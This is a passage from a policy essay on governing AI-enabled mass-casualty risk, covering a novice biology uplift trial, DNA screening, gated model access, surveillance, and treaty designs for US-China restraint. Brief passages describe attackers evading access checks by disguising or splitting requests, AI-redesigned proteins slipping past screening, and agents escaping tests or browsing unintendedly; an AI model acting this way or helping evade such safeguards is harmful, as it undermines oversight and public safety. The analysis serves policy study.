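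Hong and colleagues also looked at how far people got before they stopped. Those with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a statistical model that combined all the tasks, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

Participants had trouble getting correct answers on the tasks that involved analysing genetic sequences. People who know little biology can't easily tell when a model is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show how to hold a pipette. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

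These results count against the idea that a chatbot in mid-2025 could turn an ordinary person into a competent virologist. If the number of capable people in the earlier example grew in proportion to the estimated benefit, from 100 to about 140, the yearly chance of an attempt would rise from 1 to 1.4 per cent. A hundredfold increase in capable people would raise it to 63 per cent.

But the trial was too small to settle much about its main outcome. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of participants to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested average novices, whereas an attacker might be unusually able or already have a biology degree.

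The trial can't show how much later models would help novices either. It ended in August 2025, and its participants used chatbots. An agent that can plan an experiment, check its own work for hours and detect a user's mistakes from a photograph might help more. Later models may also make fewer of the errors in genetic analysis that held participants back, though better analysis would not improve participants' manual skills. Equipment that automates laboratory work could eventually reduce the need for those skills. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

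Other limits of the trial make its results overstate what novices could do alone. Its participants had a stocked laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials in secret. They also completed the steps separately and never had to combine them into one project.

### What developers concluded

AI developers have set their own thresholds for this danger. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or similar weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology from July and GPT-5 from August, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

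Participants in the trial used Opus 4, and GPT-5 once it came out, so the trial tested some of the models that had worried their developers. It found at most a modest benefit from using them. This is compatible with the developers' warnings, because they said only that they couldn't rule out the danger. Developers also rely heavily on written tests, on which models often beat experts, and the trial suggests that these tests overstate what a beginner can do in a laboratory with a model's help.

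The developers were still right to be cautious, because they had to decide before anyone had run such a trial. New models can also make a trial's results out of date before researchers publish them. This trial's report appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and open-weight models take roughly that long to catch up with closed ones.

### Keeping the ingredients scarce

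Governments have prevented nuclear terrorism mainly by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that a small laboratory can do the final work on a bomb, but that making these materials usually takes large plants that inspectors and satellites can find. No group outside government is known to have had a nuclear weapon.

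AI could weaken this barrier by replacing scarce expertise, including expertise in hiding a plant. Allison and Herzog model the contest between evasion and detection by subtracting a detection index from an evasion index. They start detection at 50 and evasion at 20, so detection leads by 30 points. They expect evasion to improve steadily, because companies build general models that also learn the relevant science, while detection improves in jumps after a crisis. For example, if evasion gained 10 points a year and detection gained 20 every fourth year, the lead would disappear in the third year.

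Allison and Herzog call the index a way of organising thought rather than a forecast, and they mostly have governments in mind. They also cite the scholar Alexander Montgomery's view that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes. A small group would presumably struggle more. AI can explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply the enrichment plant, so nuclear weapons will probably remain mostly out of private hands.

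The obvious AI counterpart to uranium is the chip. States that control large collections of chips can stop a small group from training its own frontier model, but not from running one that someone else has trained, because running a model takes far fewer chips and millions of harmless customers rent chips every day. Training a model to a given level of capability also takes less computing each year, so chip controls delay the spread of capability more than they prevent it.

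The weights of closed models are easier to guard than chips, since only their developers need copies, but one theft is enough to let a dangerous model spread. If ten companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of having such a model's weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 40 per cent. Shared security standards would reduce that risk, and every government would have some interest in enforcing them.

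Mutual restraint can do more about open-weight models. Millions of people can run one, but only a few companies can train a leading one and decide to publish it. Most of the leading models are American or Chinese, so the two governments could agree to bar developers from publishing a model's weights until tests show that it gives little help with mass killing. Such an agreement would restrain individuals indirectly, through companies that governments can identify, bargain with and punish.

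A ban on open weights would have serious drawbacks on republican grounds as well as commercial ones. Open weights let small countries, universities and ordinary people use AI without asking a company or a superpower for permission. Banning them would make violence by small groups less likely, but it would leave more power with the few organisations that already have the most. A ban limited to models that fail tests for particular dangers would do less damage than a general ban. But it would rely on those tests, and a developer can't recall a published model if somebody later finds a danger that the tests missed.

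Biology also has a scarce ingredient, custom DNA, which many laboratories order from specialist companies. Some of these companies check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and ask customers who they are. Bostrom would rather have a few closely monitored providers sell DNA than let anyone buy a machine to make it. If every provider screened orders and customers, a person with a dangerous plan and no laboratory connections would struggle to get started.

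Screening is largely voluntary in much of the world, so a buyer can look for a company that doesn't screen. Researchers led by a Microsoft team also reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software no longer recognised the DNA that codes for them. They worked with the software's makers to fix it before publishing, but the fixed versions still missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Screening also doesn't prevent somebody from taking a sample from an existing laboratory.

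### A duty to police one's own territory

States can also promise each other to control their own people. The United Nations Security Council made this a duty with Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the exposure of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who had sold nuclear technology to several countries. The resolution requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to guard related materials, and to control their export.

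Republican theory can explain such a rule well. Each government limits what people in its territory can do because it wants other governments to do the same, although individuals never sign anything. But the Council's 15 members imposed the rule on all other states, and its five permanent members can veto any change to it. Some governments complained at the time that the Council was acting as a world legislature.

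Its record is mixed. More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have reported on what they have done, and many have passed new laws. But the reports mostly describe laws, and the committee that receives them cannot punish a state that ignores the duty. Some countries have too few trained inspectors and customs officers to do what they have promised.

The duty also has little effect where a government doesn't control its territory. The Islamic State captured parts of Iraq and Syria, made mustard gas there and used it in 2015. The absence of nuclear attacks since Resolution 1540 is weak evidence that the resolution works, because there were none in the 58 years before it either.

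A toy calculation shows how much gaps in policing matter. Suppose that 10,000 people are capable of an attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year, and that 95 per cent of them live in countries whose police stop 99 attempts in 100. The other 5 per cent live where nobody stops them. Policing cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 63 to about 6 per cent, but more than four fifths of the remaining risk comes from that 5 per cent.

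A state could try to close these gaps by prosecuting people for what they do abroad. Morgan (2011) wrote *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence* for a workshop on this kind of jurisdiction and its use against nuclear proliferation. Nautilus gives a smaller example from Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum's book *The Future of Violence*. An American court jailed a Californian for six years for blackmailing women through their computers, but he might have escaped punishment if he had lived in a country unwilling or unable to investigate him. Extending the law abroad can help against blackmailers, who want to enjoy the money, but it does little to deter people who are willing to die. Powerful states can also use it to bully weak ones.

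Resolution 1540 covers weapons and their materials but does not mention AI. States could adopt a similar duty to secure dangerous model weights and investigate people who use AI to prepare mass killing. Negotiating a treaty would take longer than a Security Council vote, but governments that helped write the rules would have less reason to resent them.

### Limiting access to dangerous features

A developer can sell a model to everyone while reserving some capabilities for customers it has vetted. Filters block most users from getting detailed help with dangerous biology or hacking, but a vaccine researcher or security firm can apply for wider access. This gated access preserves much of the benefit of a general model, because very few customers need the blocked help.

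Filters are a reasonable way to withhold help from criminals but a poor way to find them. Suppose a model has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only roughly one flagged user in a thousand would be a plotter. Refusing to answer the innocent users would be a nuisance to them, but sending police to their homes would be outrageous.

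Attackers can try to get around access checks by disguising a request, splitting it into harmless-looking questions, stealing a researcher's account or switching to a developer with weaker rules. States could address the last problem by requiring the same minimum checks everywhere. Otherwise, careful companies would lose customers to careless ones. The rules would also have to define who counts as a legitimate researcher. If American companies alone decided this, scientists in poorer countries could be locked out.

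No agreement on gates can control an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If open models are about six months behind, a gate gives defenders about six months with a new capability before attackers get it. That helps in repairing software, but it is very little time to develop and manufacture a vaccine.

### Better defences

Defences can work without anyone knowing who the attacker is. Fixing a software flaw keeps out teenagers as well as spies, and good ventilation reduces infection whether a disease came from a laboratory or a market. Bostrom favours "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that, if possible, the protection arrives first. Better detection of disease outbreaks is one of his examples.

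Small improvements in defence against disease can have large effects. Suppose each infected person would infect three others without protection. Masks, ventilation and vaccines that prevent 60 per cent of infections reduce that number to 1.2, so the outbreak still grows. If they prevent 70 per cent, the number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. Attackers may try again, but each attack does much less harm.

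Governments also need less trust to cooperate on defence. A country that improves its hospitals and ventilation benefits even if its neighbours do nothing, and it protects its neighbours by stopping outbreaks at home. A rich country therefore has a selfish reason to help a poor one do the same. Some defensive work can still look threatening, because scientists who study how to stop a pathogen may learn how to use it.

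Defence is not guaranteed to win, however. Bostrom notes that we may never have adequate protection against nuclear explosions, and that destruction could keep its advantage over protection even once technology has fully matured. Defence is also slow when it requires rebuilding millions of rooms. If the earlier example had 10,000 capable people, defences would have to stop 99 of every 100 attempts to reduce the yearly chance of a catastrophe to about 1 per cent.

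### Would policing everyone create the hierarchy republicans fear?

If these measures fail, governments may turn to watching people. Bostrom describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that this would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

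Such a system would give whoever ran it enormous power. It could identify strike organisers as easily as bomb-makers, and because AI would do most of the watching, few employees would be in a position to object. Bostrom includes privacy protections and oversight of the officers. He also acknowledges the danger of despotism and says he isn't judging whether the benefits outweigh it. But under his hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to dominate other states and impose the necessary measures. That would be hierarchy in Deudney's sense, over states as well as citizens.

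*The Next Lenin*, published in The National Interest, argues that only an oppressive police state could assure total government control over new tools of mass destruction. The think tank AEI accepts that liberal societies can't monitor every garage, but considers the pursuit of perfect safety the greater mistake. It calls the belief that advanced surveillance can provide such safety the "Minority Report Fallacy", after the film about police who arrest people for future crimes.

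The inequality used earlier for anarchy among states helps to locate this disagreement. Suppose every attempt succeeds unless surveillance stops it, and surveillance stops nine in ten but adds a 2 per cent yearly chance of a tyranny as bad as the attack. With 100 capable people, surveillance cuts the yearly risk of an attack from 1 to 0.1 per cent, which is too small a reduction to justify the added risk of tyranny. With 10,000, it cuts the risk of an attack from 63 to about 10 per cent, which is large enough to justify it.

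So someone who values liberty highly could still accept severe surveillance if enough people had the means of mass murder. But the case for such surveillance is weak as long as the evidence resembles that from the biology trial. The calculation also overstates the case if tyranny would last, and it might, because a government with automated police could be very hard to remove.

Surveillance would also have to be almost perfect. If successful attacks occurred at an average rate of one every ten years, the chance of at least one within a decade would be about 63 per cent. People would have given up their privacy and probably suffered the catastrophe anyway. This is a good reason to put defence first and keep dangerous ingredients scarce, since both reduce reliance on surveillance.

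Governments can monitor materials without monitoring most people. Screening DNA orders, for example, affects only the few people who buy DNA, unlike a compulsory camera, which affects everyone. Screening can also keep orders confidential, because software can compare an encrypted order with an encrypted list of forbidden items and report only a match. Investigators who wanted more information would need a judge's permission, and independent auditors could examine a record of every search. These rules would make abuse harder, but officials could still widen the list, and a secret service could ignore the rules unless an outside body had the power to inspect and punish it.

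Bostrom would reply that a slow, limited system may be useless in an emergency. A scientific paper could reveal an easy way to kill millions, leaving only days or hours to act, but a surveillance network takes years to build. He suggests governments could build the network in advance and leave most of it unused, though he admits that even this would bring some of the harms of full surveillance.

A republican could require a court and a legislature to approve switching on an emergency surveillance system, and make the approval expire after a few weeks. But the cameras would already be in place, and a leader planning a coup might turn them on without approval. Governments can prepare for many of the same emergencies by stockpiling masks, building vaccine factories and keeping offline copies of important software, none of which a ruler could use to watch the public.

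## What institutions would mutual restraint need, and how do they compare with the alternatives?

Courts, legislatures and auditors can restrain a government at home, but no comparable bodies restrain governments in their AI dealings with each other. Anyone who wants mutual restraint therefore has to say what such bodies would do and who could stop them if they went wrong.

Republics and alliances have long used limits on arsenals, divided control, mutual vetoes, dispersed capability, and common bodies with narrow powers. Applying these devices to AI is an inference from Deudney's theory, not his proposal.

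### Republican devices for AI

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. An AI treaty could similarly limit how many chips each country uses for training, but that would write a ranking into the treaty. Japan's navy resented its lower figure, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. A limit on the size of a single training run is easier to accept because it is the same for everyone, although the country with more chips could still do more runs.

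Limits on computing also go out of date much faster than limits on ships. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the limit has to fall by two thirds a year to hold capability steady. Governments took seven years to get from a 1961 United Nations resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons to the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After seven years at that rate, a fixed limit would allow a training run almost 2,200 times as effective as at the start.

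AI changes too fast for any treaty that needs ratification for every change, as critics of institutions argue. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, avoids this delay for some changes. A two-thirds vote of its members, including majorities of both richer and poorer countries, can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The new limits bind all members about six months later without ratification, though adding a new chemical requires it. An AI treaty could likewise let a common body lower a training limit without letting it take on new powers. In the six months before the new limit took effect, training would become only about 1.7 times as efficient. But the protocol's members have in practice decided by consensus, so it is weak evidence that a great power would accept being outvoted. Six months would also be far too long if AI could advance decisively within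 weeks.

Division of control means that nobody can use a dangerous thing alone. Between 1958 and 1963, Britain hosted American Thor missiles that could launch a nuclear attack only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key. Engineers could divide control of a dangerous AI model by encrypting its weights and giving each of several governments part of the key. This would work less well than it did for the missiles, because once the governments have unlocked the model to run it, whoever controls the computers might copy the weights and run them without the keys. The governments would therefore also have to share control of the building that houses the computers.

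The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the parties disagree. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can block action against itself, so its veto protects it even when it breaks the rules. The Baruch Plan would have removed this veto for nuclear violations, which was one reason the Soviet Union opposed it. If the United States and China both had to approve any training run above an agreed size, a veto would prevent the run from starting, so neither government could use its veto to protect its own project.

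Vetoes can also ruin a state that allows them on every decision. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any laws. Foreign governments bribed deputies to use the veto, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided the whole country among themselves. An AI body should therefore require unanimous consent for decisions about a few named dangers, but not for its budget or choice of inspectors.

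Spreading a shared project's chips across its member countries makes it harder for any one member to take everything. Suppose five countries each host 20,000 of a project's 100,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 29 days on all the chips but 145 days on one country's share. If a host seized only its own share, the others would have almost four extra months to respond. But this helps only with models that nobody has trained yet. If every site held a copy of a finished model, a thief would have five places to steal it from. The members should therefore spread out the chips but keep the weights in as few places as possible, which rules out publishing them.

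A common body with narrow powers can do a job that its members don't trust each other to do. For example, any member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can demand an inspection of a suspect site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the organisation's 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours, so the accuser doesn't need a majority to send inspectors, and the suspect needs 31 votes to stop them. An AI inspectorate could copy this rule, but it might not be enough, because no member requested such an inspection in the organisation's first 25 years. Governments may hesitate to make a public accusation even when they would easily win the vote.

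### A treaty that would halt the race

The most detailed attempt to combine these devices is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Aaron Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more capable general AI until it can proceed safely, but people could keep using existing models.

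The draft treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers must declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and let the coalition monitor them. The draft also caps further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP. By common estimates, training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, which the treaty would have allowed, and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, roughly twenty times the limit.

Owners also have to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it where the coalition can monitor it. This threshold fits the training limits fairly well. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost five years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. But someone with 160 hidden chips could reach the ban in six months.

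Such low limits make the treaty much more intrusive than Daley's sample rule, which only requires inspectors to find collections of about 10,000 chips. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $480,000 at the price used earlier, so many universities and small companies would need to register. Inspectors would also have to find secret sites far too small for satellites to spot.

Scher and colleagues know that better algorithms would weaken their limits, so their draft also forbids research that would advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The ban addresses a real gap, but it requires governments to police ideas. Inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's work, while officials looking for forbidden research have to read scientists' papers and perhaps their messages. A government could easily use that power against scientists it dislikes. In terms of the earlier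 inequality, the draft reduces the risk of catastrophe but raises t, the yearly chance of despotism, by more than a limit on chips alone would.

Enforcement starts with inspections, intelligence and protection for whistleblowers. Members could then respond to a violation with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against the offending site. They could also act against states that never joined.

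The treaty's technical body would have no army, so its members could stop it by withholding their help. The United States or China could do this alone, because nobody else could force either of them to comply. But refusing to join would not protect a small country accused of hiding chips. The two great powers would jointly rule everyone else on this subject. Requiring an independent court to see the evidence before any attack would reduce the danger, though the court could not stop Washington and Beijing if they ignored it.

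Somebody must also decide when superintelligence is no longer premature. The ban may be permanent if a single country can veto ending it, but if the two leaders can end it by themselves, they can choose a moment that suits them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt such an agreement, and warn that progress in AI could make it less effective.

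### Projects that several states own

Governments that don't want to stop developing advanced AI could develop it together. In a multi-sovereign project, every member could monitor the work and halt anything it considered dangerous. This applies mutual restraint most directly, because no member has to trust a majority, a director or the country that hosts the computers.

A legal right to halt a project needs a physical means of enforcement. If the chips are in Nevada, the American government could ignore a Chinese order to stop. Engineers could make training depend on signed permissions that each member renews every few hours, so that the run stops if any permission lapses. The host might still remove this mechanism, so members would need guards at the site or chips of their own elsewhere. They would also need inspectors to check that nobody was running a second project in secret.

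A member could also misuse its right to halt the shared project, for example to let its own companies catch up. The members could limit this by allowing each member one solo halt a year, which would expire after 30 days unless another member supported it. Five members acting separately could then stop the project for at most 150 days a year. But if a member was right about a danger and couldn't persuade anyone else, work would resume after 30 days. Halts that don't expire are safer against a reckless majority, but governments are more likely to stay in the project if solo halts are temporary.

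Any member could stop a multi-sovereign body if its shutdown switches work. The more likely failure is that no state would join, because a state that expects to win alone has little reason to let a rival switch off its best AI project.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, suggests a design that requires less of the leading state. Intelsat was an international organisation founded in 1964 to build and own a global system of communications satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar think it is a better model than the Manhattan Project or the CERN physics laboratory, because most uses of advanced AI will probably be commercial. They argue that both the United States and its allies benefited much more from Intelsat than they would have if the United States had acted alone.

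Members voted roughly in proportion to their investment. The American member, the company Comsat, started with 61 per cent of the votes, and Western European members together had 30.5 per cent. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, so Comsat needed support from others, and members with more than 26.5 per cent between them could block a decision. The Europeans could do so if nearly all of them voted together. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped each member's share of the votes on the governing board at 40 per cent.

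Intelsat shows that a leading state will sometimes accept rules that gradually reduce its control, at least when it wants partners' money and markets. It is weaker evidence about restraint between rivals, because the Soviet Union stayed out and helped set up a competing organisation, Intersputnik. An AI project on the same model might unite the United States with its allies but leave the race with China unchanged.

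A country that seized an Intelsat ground station would have gained little it could use alone, but a country that seized an AI project's main data centre might gain a finished superintelligence. The partners could outvote the United States, but they couldn't stop it from taking over computers on its own territory. Sharing the keys and spreading the chips across several countries would therefore matter more than the voting rules.

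### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far, the United States and China have agreed only to talk. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they decided to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They held their first dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the two sides.

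Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, he and Trump agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House text calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the next exchange would occur "by November", while the Chinese text refers to AI and says "in November". The difference in names probably matters little, since Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

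Public statements about the U.S.-China channel for reporting AI incidents leave out important details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that they don't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents either side must report, or what should happen after a report. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

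Washington and Moscow were more specific. Important messages took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and by the following June the two governments had agreed on a hotline, specifying the cable, the backup radio link and the teleprinters. A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. An AI version could require each government to report any agent that escapes from a test and enters a computer system in the other's country, set a deadline for the report, and name an office that answers at all hours.

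Even a well-defined channel is useless if one side doesn't answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The AI channel also seems to depend on a forum that could easily break down for other reasons. The two countries' trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An emergency channel should be separate from tariff disputes.

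It is not publicly known whether the exchange due by November took place. Bessent had said he expected it to cover pre-release testing of advanced models. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as 27 November. But The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post in December, describes the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear. It adds that Bessent and He didn't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The two sides may have met quietly on the 27th, but neither is known to have announced a meeting or a decision.

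Trump and Xi themselves discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent says they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's foreign ministry said AI should stay under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to a Czech account, volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would be broader if China shares Bessent's version of it.

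TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither the United States nor China has explained how it would check the other's compliance. They would also have to decide whether a human must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Until they do, an army could let software choose hundreds of targets an hour and truthfully say that an officer had approved the plan.

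Reporting incidents has more support than slowing down. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, said "Development is paramount". But another Chinese expert, Gong Ke, called for mandatory incident reporting and wants the United States and China to agree on how to define AI accidents. Both countries have incidents to report. In Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), the Chinese company Tencent admits that some agents showed unintended web-browsing behaviour, though it found no deliberate targeting.

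Reporting could therefore start soon, but it would burden the two sides differently. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal anything that might hurt their reputation abroad. A private channel between governments would suit them better than public disclosure. The American side would then have to keep some Chinese failures secret, even from customers of the companies involved.

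### From an incident channel to a union

Inoguchi's complaint that Deudney leaves the path to a union unclear also applies to AI. A plausible sequence would begin with incident reports, followed by joint tests of monitoring equipment, declarations of large training runs, inspections, and finally limits that neither side could change alone. Each stage would give officials some practice working together before they took a larger risk.

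Precedents show that such a sequence can succeed or stop partway. The superpowers had a hotline in 1963 but no on-site inspections of their missiles until 1988, and they never shared control of them. France, West Germany and four neighbours put their coal and steel under a common authority in the 1950s and eventually helped to create the European Union, but all six were democracies under United States protection. One can fairly easily see how an incident channel could lead to arms control, but nobody has shown how it could lead to the kind of union that Deudney thinks nuclear weapons already require. Chan considers even an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

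American export controls show why the sequence could fail early. The United States restricts the advanced chips that China can buy and has tightened the rules on renting them abroad, without accepting any limit on its own chips in return. Such controls may be sensible policy, but they are not mutual restraint, and Chinese officials have reason to suspect that a proposed limit is another way to keep China behind. An American government that wanted a treaty could offer to relax some of these controls as inspections began.

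### Can an autocracy keep such a bargain?

The unions Deudney uses as models were made up of republics, whose legislatures, courts and newspapers could help hold them to an agreement. China's leaders face few such checks. If they began a secret AI training run, no Chinese court would stop them, and a journalist who reported it would probably go to prison. The United States might be held by its own institutions to a treaty that China kept only when convenient.

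The Soviet Union is a good test of this objection, because it had hardly any internal checks either. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, with each side inspecting the other.

The Soviet Union broke other agreements. The 1972 treaty on missile defences restricted where each side could put its early-warning radars, and the Soviets built one in a forbidden location near Krasnoyarsk. The United States discovered it by satellite in 1983. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Its secret biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty with no inspections, lasted much longer.

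The Soviet Union kept an agreement when inspectors could see what it was doing, and eventually corrected a violation that satellites had exposed. It cheated most where nobody could check. The missile treaty's later history fits this pattern. Inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile from 2008 onwards, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. These few cases show that an autocracy can keep a major arms agreement, but they can't prove that inspections made the difference, especially as Soviet leaders also wanted to save money and improve relations.

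Internal checks do not always favour restraint either, because a legislature that can stop a president from breaking a treaty can also stop the president from joining one. The US Senate, for example, never ratified SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range missiles and bombers.

Regime type therefore does not rule out an agreement on things that outsiders can check, such as large data centres. It is a much bigger problem for promises about small research projects or software inside weapons, where a whistleblower or a court might be the only safeguard. It is also a serious problem for a full union. The Soviet Union and the United States limited certain weapons as separate states, without giving each other any say in how they governed.

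### Mutual restraint and its rivals

Instead of mutual restraint, governments could rely on threats of sabotage, as in MAIM, hope that one state becomes dominant, or try to form a world government. The judgements in the table are inferences from the evidence and arguments so far.

| Arrangement | War between states | Tyranny | Small groups | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint | Less likely if each side can see violations in time | Members check each other, but the strongest may jointly dominate outsiders | Some protection, through the companies and suppliers that governments control | In stages, by agreement; slow and easy to reverse |
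| Deterrence by sabotage | Could delay a bid for dominance, but rewards early attacks on poor information | No common ruler, and no protection from one's own government | Very little, and lax security makes models easier to steal | Any state with strong cyber forces can start |
| One dominant state | Very dangerous during the race; probably rare afterwards | Very high risk, because no outsider can resist | Strong, if it polices the whole world | By winning the race and getting a decisive strategic advantage |
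| World government | Rare, though civil war is possible | High risk, because nobody can leave or appeal to a rival power | Strong, because one set of rules applies everywhere | By consent, which looks remote, or by conquest |

Those who prefer a dominant state can argue that the danger under mutual restraint never ends, whereas a race ends once somebody wins. Suppose mutual restraint carries a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophic war each year, while a race for dominance carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, followed by a 0.2 per cent chance each year that the winner becomes a tyranny. Over 50 years, the cumulative risks are almost equal, at 22 per cent for mutual restraint and 23 per cent for the race. Over a century, mutual restraint is riskier, at 39 per cent against 30.

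These invented figures don't allow for the parties getting better at restraining each other. If they halved the yearly risk of war after 20 years, the risk over the whole century would fall to 26 per cent. A dominant state might improve too, but its subjects couldn't make it do so. The comparison also counts a war and a tyranny as equally bad, although a tyranny with automated police might last much longer. The argument for dominance is therefore strongest for someone who expects the race to be short and safe and the winner to remain benign, and Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to doubt all three.

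World government is harder to distinguish from mutual restraint than the table suggests. A world federation could have divided powers, elections and courts, which Deudney would recognise as republican. He cares most about whether its members could still resist it, as the early American states could with their own militias. If a world government held all the advanced AI and automated forces, its constitution would restrain it only as long as the people running it chose to obey it. A common body that can halt AI training but has no forces of its own leaves more power with its members.

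The police powers that would help a world government stop small groups are also the ones most useful to a tyrant. Mutual restraint offers weaker protection against small groups. It would become a worse choice than world government if very large numbers of people could carry out an attack as deadly as a major war, but the trial with 153 novices gives no evidence that mid-2025 models had given that many people this ability.

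A government can begin to race or prepare sabotage on its own, but a treaty needs at least two willing parties. States are therefore likely to build cyber forces and larger AI projects while they are still discussing what counts as an incident.
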